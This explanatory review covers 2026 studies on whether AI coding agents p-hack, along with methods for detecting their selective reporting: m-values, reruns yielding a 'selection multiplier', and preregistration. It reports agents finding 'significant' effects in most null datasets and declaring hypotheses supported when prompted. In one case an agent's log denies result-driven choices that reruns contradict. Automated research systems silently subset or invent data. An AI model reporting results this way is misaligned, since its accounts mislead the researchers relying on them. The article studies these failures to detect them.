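Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the 42 human teams. Of these m-values, 13.5% were below 0.05, whereas random draws from the agents' distribution would give 5%. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' results had m-values below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. Miao and colleagues regard this as consistent with substantial selective reporting.

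It is also consistent with people using methods that the agents didn't. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of model that never appeared in the comparison set, and a different type of model can easily give a more extreme result. Miao and colleagues report extremely small p-values for the difference between the human and agent distributions, but their test treats the 897 analyses as independent, although each team contributed an average of about 21. They also left out the teams with middling beliefs. If those teams had just as many extreme results, a desire to confirm a belief would be an unlikely explanation.

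Even if the agents' distribution were exactly right for humans, 5% of unselected reports would fall below 0.05 by chance. Chance could therefore account for up to 37% of the human analyses below 0.05.

### Which agents and which prompts?

Nobody knows the true distribution of acceptable analyses, so an m-value depends on who or what supplied the comparison set. Suppose a report has a z-score of −4. In the comparison set, 10% of the analyses that use the stock of immigrants are at least that negative, and none of those that use the flow are. If the agents use the stock half the time, 5% of all their analyses are at least as negative as the report, and m is 0.10. If a different prompt leads them to use the stock only a fifth of the time, the share drops to 2% and m to 0.04, which makes the same report on the same data look suspicious.

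Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the m-value depends on the agents, beliefs and prompts, and say that anyone who reports one should fix and publish the procedure. When they rebuilt the comparison set with Codex and GPT-5.4, the ranking of the human analyses barely changed (a correlation of 0.93), and the two sets agreed on whether m was below 0.05 in 93% of cases. This is more reassuring for the group as a whole than for a single report. If both sets flagged about the same number of analyses, roughly a quarter of those flagged using one set would not have been flagged using the other.

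Two AI models can also share analytical habits that people lack. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with human teams on the same immigration question. Claude Code's preferred statistical model usually included both the stock and the flow of immigrants, while none of the 342 sampled human models did. The agents' models resembled each other more than they resembled the human ones. The largest cluster of identical models contained 18 among the agents and three among the humans. If a comparison set contains many near-copies of one analysis, they all count towards the m-value, and a report that resembles them looks more typical than it should.

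Two-thirds of Miao and colleagues' agents started with a strong opinion, and they found results that a neutral analyst might never have reached. Including these agents helps show which results are possible, but it may also widen the distribution, which would make a report by an equally opinionated human look more ordinary.

### Two studies in which beliefs mattered less

Alizadeh and colleagues used Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, both newer than the models Miao and colleagues used. They ran each agent 20 times with each of three prompts. The first prompt was neutral. In the second, they told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduced support for social policies and so favoured tougher laws. In the third, they asked it to try defensible alternatives and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

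The stated belief changed which methods the agents used, but the average estimate only moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in five of 20 runs, up from two, and Codex did so in four, up from three. These increases could easily be due to chance.

The request to favour the hypothesis had little effect on the estimates either. In Claude Code's runs, the share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. But the number of runs in which Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported rose from two to 18 out of 20. For Codex, that number rose only from three to five.

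In the third prompt, Claude Code was asked to base its conclusion on significantly negative results. It could do so without changing its estimates, because it fitted about 53 models per run, and even with the neutral prompt an average run had around ten such results.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute most of the change to missing decision rules. With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included a rule for what would count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. With the request, only eight did, and Claude Code declared support in at least ten of the other 12 runs.

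That leaves much unexplained. Since 18 of the 20 runs declared support, at least six of the eight with a rule must have done so. None of the 11 runs with a rule declared support under the neutral prompt. Some of the new rules were looser, and one run adopted a rule after seeing the results that counted how many estimates pointed in the right direction, whether or not they were significant. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, down from ten. A rule written in advance evidently gives little protection if the same agent can make it lenient or ignore it.

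Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran a larger experiment with older models. They used four models (Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models), five prompts and three questions:

- whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players
- whether AI assistance makes programmers slower
- whether people who watch more television news have a closer match between their political label and their policy views

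The first question comes from an earlier study in which 20 of 29 human teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

Every agent had to estimate a quantity that Bertran and colleagues fixed in advance. A sceptical prompt described the hypothesis as implausible and another described it as plausible, and their results differed modestly. Two others instructed the agent to search for specifications that supported the hypothesis, and the stronger one required the agent to succeed by any means and not to mention the instruction. This prompt raised the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question, compared with the sceptical prompt.

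Bertran and colleagues' AI auditor read the full transcript of each run, including discarded results. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs with the neutral, sceptical and enthusiastic prompts, and 53% and 57% with the two prompts in which the researchers asked for supporting evidence. In total, 3,303 of 4,946 runs (67%) passed. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the differences between prompts but did not eliminate them. Miao and colleagues' reviewer, which read only summaries, passed about as many reports from one side as from the other. Comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of reading transcripts, because Bertran and colleagues asked for much more blatant searching in their prompts.

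| Study | Task for each agent | Effect of a stated belief | Effect of asking for supportive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Fit 100 specifications and report one | Opposing findings on immigration, a gap of 0.020 | Not tested |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Plan and run a study, with any number of models | No detectable change in estimates or conclusions | Support rose from 2 to 18 of 20 runs (Claude Code) and from 3 to 5 (Codex) |
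| Bertran and colleagues | Estimate a quantity fixed in advance | Modest | Support 34 to 66 points higher than with a sceptical prompt |

A belief alone mattered much more in the first study, probably because of differences in the tasks more than in the models or questions. Miao and colleagues told their agents to recall their perspective before every round, and pointed out that changing the control variables could change the sign of the result. They also required every agent to try 100 specifications and report one, which encourages forking paths. Alizadeh and colleagues mentioned the belief once and averaged all the statistical models an agent ran, so their estimates could not show bias in which result an agent would choose to report. In Miao and colleagues' first round, before the agents had seen any results, the beliefs made almost no difference either.

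Alizadeh and colleagues contrast their agents with the human teams, whose results they say followed the teams' politics. In their own figures, the human difference is small. The third of teams most opposed to immigration averaged −0.013, and the middle third averaged −0.001. If Auspurg and Brüderl are right, people and agents may not differ here at all.

### What an extreme result proves

A low m-value means that few analyses in the comparison set gave a result like the reported one. A researcher would get a low value by trying many specifications and choosing the most dramatic, but also by running a single, better analysis that hardly anyone else had thought of. Suppose 95 of 100 analysts study the names of all hurricanes since 1950, and the other five use only the storms since 1979, when male and female names began to alternate. If the five get unusual results, their m-values will be low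 even though their design is better.

Borjas and Breznau make the same point about the human teams. Participants had graded each other's models from a description of the method, without seeing the results or knowing whose model it was. On a standardised scale, moderate teams scored 0.35 on average, anti-immigration teams 0.03 and pro-immigration teams −0.33. These scores suggest that the more opinionated teams used worse methods, but Borjas and Breznau note that graders may just have preferred conventional models. All the teams had begun by reproducing an earlier study that found no effect, and conventional models tended to repeat that finding, though an unconventional model might still be closer to the truth.

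Selection doesn't always produce an extreme result. An analyst who wants a significant negative effect of immigration needs a z-score of only −1.96, well within the agents' range of −5.3 to 2.9. The analyst could try 100 specifications, report the first that reached significance and still get an unremarkable m-value. The m-value is therefore more useful for detecting exaggerated claims than ordinary p-hacking.

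A flagged result is therefore a reason to read the analysis closely. For example, the team with the z-score of −12.2 reported a coefficient of −0.35. On the scale that Miao and colleagues use for the human gap, this would mean that one extra percentage point of immigrants cuts support for welfare by 35 percentage points. That is hard to believe, so a reader would want to know whether the team used a different scale or made a mistake. A z-score so far from zero is also odd in data with only about 107 combinations of country and year. These are better grounds for doubt than the m-value because they concern the analysis itself.

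The dispute over Borjas and Breznau's own result shows why counting analyses can't replace reading them. They ran 883 versions of their regression, and ideology had a significant effect at the 10% level in 88% of them. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions, and according to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, only three showed a significant positive effect. Those three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two similar ones. Whether the finding looks typical or extreme therefore depends on the set of versions, and choosing between the sets requires checking how Borjas and Breznau coded the disciplines of four teams.

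## Coding agents on data with no effects and how selection is detected

Nobody knows how much immigration changes support for the welfare state, so an agent that reports an unusual answer might be right. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, avoided this problem by giving agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero.

Gunsilius and colleagues ran four agents on 100 datasets. Each dataset described an invented employment programme with 2,000 participants, half of them assigned to it at random. It included nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and psychological distress, each measured after 6 and 12 months. In the prompt, they asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study. They encouraged the agent to explore the data, but also told it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

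| Agent | Datasets in which it reported a significant finding |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

A single test planned in advance would have been significant in 5% of the datasets. An agent that tested each of the 18 outcome measures once and reported the best result would get a significant result in about 60% of the datasets if the measures were independent, and in fewer if they were correlated. The two OpenAI models must therefore have done more than this, for example by restricting the sample or changing the control variables.

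Gunsilius and colleagues found similar results with real data. They took three published experiments and replaced the real treatment with a shuffled or invented one that could have no effect. GPT-6-Luna still reported a significant finding in 97% of 102 such datasets.

The prompt invited a wide search, but the p-values these agents reported are meaningless as they stand.

### How the wording of a request matters

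Gunsilius and colleagues also reran the experiment in which Miao and colleagues had given agents opinions about immigration. With the original model, Sonnet 4.6, the results were similar. Thirteen of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect on support for welfare, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned opinion, although GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result almost every time it was asked for a compelling finding.

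*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises an earlier experiment, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, February 2026). Two coding agents analysed four published datasets with little or no effect, and their restraint depended on how the request for significant results was phrased. An agent that refuses one version of a request may therefore accept another.

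Balani and Panda gave a language model a summary of a study's results with one of four instructions: be neutral, be honest, look only for weaknesses, or look hard for anything positive. Each summary described either a real effect, an apparent effect with another explanation, a clear absence of effect, or a study too small to settle the question. They collected 30 responses for each of the 16 combinations of instruction and result.

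When the effect was real and the instruction was to look only for weaknesses, 29 of the 30 responses wrongly cast doubt on it, compared with none under the neutral instruction. When the study was too small and the instruction was to look for positive signs, all 30 responses reached a wrong conclusion. Surprisingly, most of them treated the result as good evidence that there was no effect. Only 5 of all 480 responses made a result sound better than it was.

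These figures depend on an AI judge, which compared each response with the correct interpretation. Balani and Panda report no human check of its verdicts, and the verdicts look inconsistent. The judge was supposed to record a "tone-only" shift when a response kept the correct conclusion but changed its language. When the effect was real and the instruction was hostile, it marked 97% of responses as wrong in substance and 100% as shifted in tone only, so nearly all received two contradictory labels. Each set of 30 responses also concerned a single summary. Still, the experiment is a reason not to rely on a second AI told to attack the first one's analysis, because it may reject sound findings along with false ones.

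### Rerunning the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues detect selection by restarting an agent from scratch on different data. A human analyst can't start over this way because they can't forget data they have seen. The method has five steps.

1. Save the program that the agent wrote for its chosen analysis, and call the p-value it reported p.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data, each with perhaps 200 of the 2,000 participants.
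3. Run the saved program on each subsample. A subsample is favourable if the program gives a p-value of p or lower.
4. Give favourable and unfavourable subsamples to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt.
5. Once each copy has settled on an analysis, ask it whether that analysis has the same statistical model and hypothesis as the original.

An agent that ignores the results when choosing an analysis will choose the original analysis as often on favourable subsamples as on the others. The selection multiplier, λ, is the rate at which the agent chooses the original analysis on favourable subsamples divided by the rate at which it chooses that analysis overall.

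The copies of the agent must not notice anything odd. In early trials, agents saw that the sample size in the documentation did not match the data and spent time trying to reconcile the two, so Gunsilius and colleagues changed the documentation for each subsample.

The corrected p-value follows from Bayes' rule. Let P be the p-value that the chosen analysis gives on a random dataset, and let A be the event that the agent chooses that analysis. If there is no effect, Pr(P ≤ p) = p. A reader sees the result only because the agent chose it, so the relevant probability is

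Pr(P ≤ p | A) = Pr(P ≤ p) × Pr(A | P ≤ p) / Pr(A) = p × λ.

For example, if an agent reports a p-value of 0.03 and the multiplier at that threshold is 2.42, the corrected value is 0.03 × 2.42, or about 0.07, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

To estimate λ, let a₁ be the share of reruns on favourable subsamples that choose the original analysis, and a₀ the share on the others. With no effect, a fraction p of datasets would be favourable, so the overall rate is p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀, and

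corrected p-value = p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀).

If a₁ equals a₀, the p-value stays the same. If the agent chooses the analysis only when it looks favourable, a₀ is zero and the corrected value is 1. If the agent always reports the smallest of k independent p-values, λ is (1 − (1 − p)^k)/p and the corrected value is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the chance of getting at least one p-value that small in k tests when there is no effect. With twenty tests and a p-value of 0.05, the corrected value is 64%.

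### Minimum wages and immigration

Gunsilius and colleagues applied the method to two well-known datasets, using GPT-6-Luna. Putting their counts into the formula reproduces their corrected p-values, apart from a small rounding difference.

| | Minimum wage | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Reported p-value | 0.0252 | 0.0123 |
| Same analysis on favourable subsamples | 143 of 1,135 | 79 of 500 |
| Same analysis on other subsamples | 133 of 1,850 | 32 of 500 |
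| Selection multiplier | 1.72 | 2.42 |
| Corrected p-value | 0.043 | 0.030 |

The first dataset comes from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, and neighbouring Pennsylvania, which had not. Prompted for the most statistically compelling finding that it could justify, the agent reported that New Jersey restaurants had gained about three full-time-equivalent jobs each, relative to those in Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger had estimated a gain of 2.3 jobs, with a p-value of 0.055.

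The reruns show that agents selected results through how they counted employment and whether they allowed for differences between restaurant chains. They chose each of the main options at least twice as often when it gave the lowest p-value as when it did not, and one option 12.6 times as often. Yet an AI reviewer judged 98.5% of the analyses to be methodologically sound. The corrected p-value is still below 0.05, but its upper confidence bound is 0.052, so the finding is not significant under the test of Gunsilius and colleagues.

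Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of almost exactly 1 on the same task. It declined to lead with the most compelling result, explaining that picking "the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It mentioned Card and Krueger's study in 18.7% of its runs, so it may have known which analysis economists expect, although disguising the data hardly changed the multiplier. But the same model reported significant findings in 74% of the simulated datasets. A multiplier measured for one agent with one prompt and one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how that agent will behave elsewhere.

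In the immigration application, the prompt came from an imaginary researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted to "lead with the most compelling finding". The agent tested six survey questions about welfare, got six negative estimates, and reported the one for help to the unemployed. An immigrant share 10 percentage points higher was associated with 4.6 points less support on a 100-point scale. This was the clearest result, though unwelcome to the think tank. The agent's log called the remaining regressions a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but the multiplier contradicts that description. The finding remained significant after correction, although a Bonferroni correction for six tests would have raised the p-value to 0.074.

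### How far to trust the correction

The correction cut GPT-6-Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1% on the simulated data, and from 97% to 5.9% on the three real experiments with fake treatments. Part of this drop is automatic, because the method treats a finding as not significant when the agent never chooses its original analysis again, which leaves nothing to estimate. This happened in 19 of 99 simulated analyses, even with 640 reruns.

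This caution makes the corrected test miss more real effects than a planned test would. When Gunsilius and colleagues added an employment effect that a planned test would detect 79% of the time, the corrected test detected an effect in 49.5% of datasets. With a larger effect, the figures were 99% and 88%. The immigration application also needed 1,000 reruns, which would cost about $1,700 at the $1.68 per analysis that Miao and colleagues paid.

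The most important assumption is that the prompt is fixed and was written without reference to the data. If a researcher reads the first result and then asks the agent to look again at women only, reruns of the final prompt won't include that decision. Suppose a researcher writes ten prompts, and for each one the agent runs a single independent test and reports it faithfully. Every multiplier is 1, but if there are no effects, the researcher still has a 40% chance of getting at least one significant result to publish.

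The method also makes several assumptions about the data and the agent:

- The agent must be about as selective on a small subsample as on the full data. An effect large enough to sway its choice among 2,000 people may be invisible among 200, in which case the correction can be too small, and more reruns won't help.
- The agent must choose the original analysis reasonably often. A request to "find something interesting" may lead to a different analysis almost every time.
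- The data must consist of independent units, such as people or separate restaurants. Gunsilius and colleagues exclude time series, so the method could not yet assess a claim about global temperatures since 1998.
- The p-value must be valid for an analysis fixed in advance, and the agent must describe its analysis truthfully.

The immigration application fits the first assumption poorly. The theory requires each subsample to be a small fraction of the data, but there were only 46 countries, and each subsample contained 16 of them. The last assumption also limits how a corrected p-value can be interpreted. If immigration and support for welfare both depend on something the regression omits, correcting for selection does not remove the resulting bias.

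### The agents' own corrections

Agents often try to correct for their searches. On the simulated data, GPT-6.1-Sol and the two Claude models adjusted nearly all their significant findings for multiple tests somewhere in their reports, and GPT-6-Luna adjusted 58%. But the p-value they returned as the headline finding was never adjusted. Depending on the agent, the opening of the written report gave the adjusted value for only 7% to 25% of significant findings.

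The adjustments are also unreliable. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, it counted anywhere from 6 to 194. A valid correction must count every analysis the agent might have reported on any version of the data, and the reruns produced 129. Correcting for even 38 would raise the p-value from 0.027 to 1. The agent's list was therefore incomplete, yet correcting for it was enough to make the result non-significant. The selection multiplier gives 0.053 for this agent because it corrects only for how much the results influenced the choice of analysis.

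### Two automated research systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for selection in systems that carry out machine-learning projects from the idea to the written paper. They tested two open-source systems from 2025, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented task that could not have appeared in any training data. The systems had to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes.

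For the first test, Luo and colleagues gave each system a list of 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty, with meaningless names and the best previous score on each, and asked it to choose four. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets. In 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four on the list, regardless of the order. The AI Scientist v2 did favour easy datasets. When it could see the previous scores, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest level, compared with 18.0% when the scores were removed. Both systems chose before running any experiments, so neither could have picked the datasets on which its own method did best, but easy datasets make almost any method look good.

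The second test examined how systems choose which experiment to write up. Machine-learning researchers normally compare methods on validation data and save the test data for one final measurement. Luo and colleagues took five experiments ranked from best to worst on every measure, then reversed only the test scores. A system that chose by training and validation results would have kept the same favourite. Both systems instead tended to favour experiments with high test scores, even when their other results were poor.

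This inflates a published score more when the test is small. If five methods all have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will on average score about 5 points above its true accuracy on 100 questions, but about half a point above it on 10,000.

Luo and colleagues also found that both systems sometimes used part of a dataset, or made up a new one, without saying so in the paper. To test how much a reviewer needs to see, they had language models judge whether projects contained the kinds of flaws they had studied. The models were right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is about what guessing would achieve if half the projects were flawed, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code. Their results support this, but the models were still wrong about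 one project in four, which is too often to settle a dispute alone.

### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Researchers also use language models as measuring instruments, for example to sort thousands of survey answers into categories. They can then reword the prompt until the categories support their hypothesis. Ordinary preregistration does little to prevent this, because researchers can try many prompts on an existing model before registering one.

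Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the prompt, the settings, the analysis and a list of eligible model families, then using the first eligible model released afterwards. Researchers can't tune the prompt to that model because it doesn't exist when they register. In their study of releases from August 2025 to May 2026, the median wait for an eligible model would have been about ten days.

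Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models in two tasks with known answers. In one, the models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common. In the other, they judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time, so a researcher pretending to have tested a diet between the two days should have found no effect. Thomas and colleagues counted a result as false if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or the second day as lower in at least 53% of diaries.

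| Test | False results | Did not recur with the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Their own preregistered run, both tasks | 7 | 6 (86%) |

The threshold for the diaries was low. Someone tossing a coin for each of 100 diaries would reach 53% about 31% of the time, whereas a conventional one-sided test would require 59%. Many of the false results may therefore have been due to chance, in which case they would not be expected to recur. In Thomas and colleagues' full results, 24% of 184 usable diary results crossed the threshold, and settings that had crossed it with one model did so with the next 27% of the time, which also suggests chance. This still counts in the protocol's favour, because a dishonest researcher gained almost no advantage by choosing a setting that had worked before. But it doesn't show how well the protocol would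 stop a prompt that reliably biases every model. In the peer-review task, where false results were less common, settings that had worked with one model worked with the next at about twice the overall rate.

Thomas and colleagues suggest building the protocol into automated research systems. That would help when a model's judgements are the data, but much less when an agent analyses existing figures, such as Card and Krueger's. If the registered plan specifies the regression, every competent model will get the same answer, so waiting for a new model adds nothing. But if the plan leaves the choice of regression to the agent, the new model can search the data as freely as the old one.

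### What each kind of access allows

| Available to the reader | What the reader can check | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Final text | The reasons given for the period, group and baseline, and any stated number of tests | Whatever the author left out |
| Text and data | Whether other dates or a specification curve give a different answer, and the m-value | A search that ended in an ordinary-looking result |
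| Logs and code | How many analyses the agent discarded, and when it changed its plan | What it would have done with other data |
| A rerunnable agent | The selection multiplier | Choices made by the person who wrote the prompt |

The think-tank analysis shows why the order matters, because only the reruns measured how much the results had influenced the agent. Someone with the data could have compared the analysis with 811 others by agents working on the same question, which give it an m-value of 0.23, well within the ordinary range. The log contains six regressions and the agent's denial that the results had influenced it.

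Logs can also be incomplete. OpenAI's models return summaries of their reasoning instead of the full text, so Gunsilius and colleagues expect that agents compare results more often than the logs show. A researcher can also run ten sessions and submit only the log of the best one. Reruns do not expose this selection either. The simplest protection is to register the prompt and the number of sessions beforehand.

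Rerunning an agent requires the same model, prompt, software and data, but companies withdraw old models. Luo and colleagues had to replace the model that wrote code for The AI Scientist v2 because Anthropic had announced that it would withdraw Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A journal that wanted to measure an agent's selection would probably have to do it while reviewing the paper, because two years later it might be impossible to run the agent.
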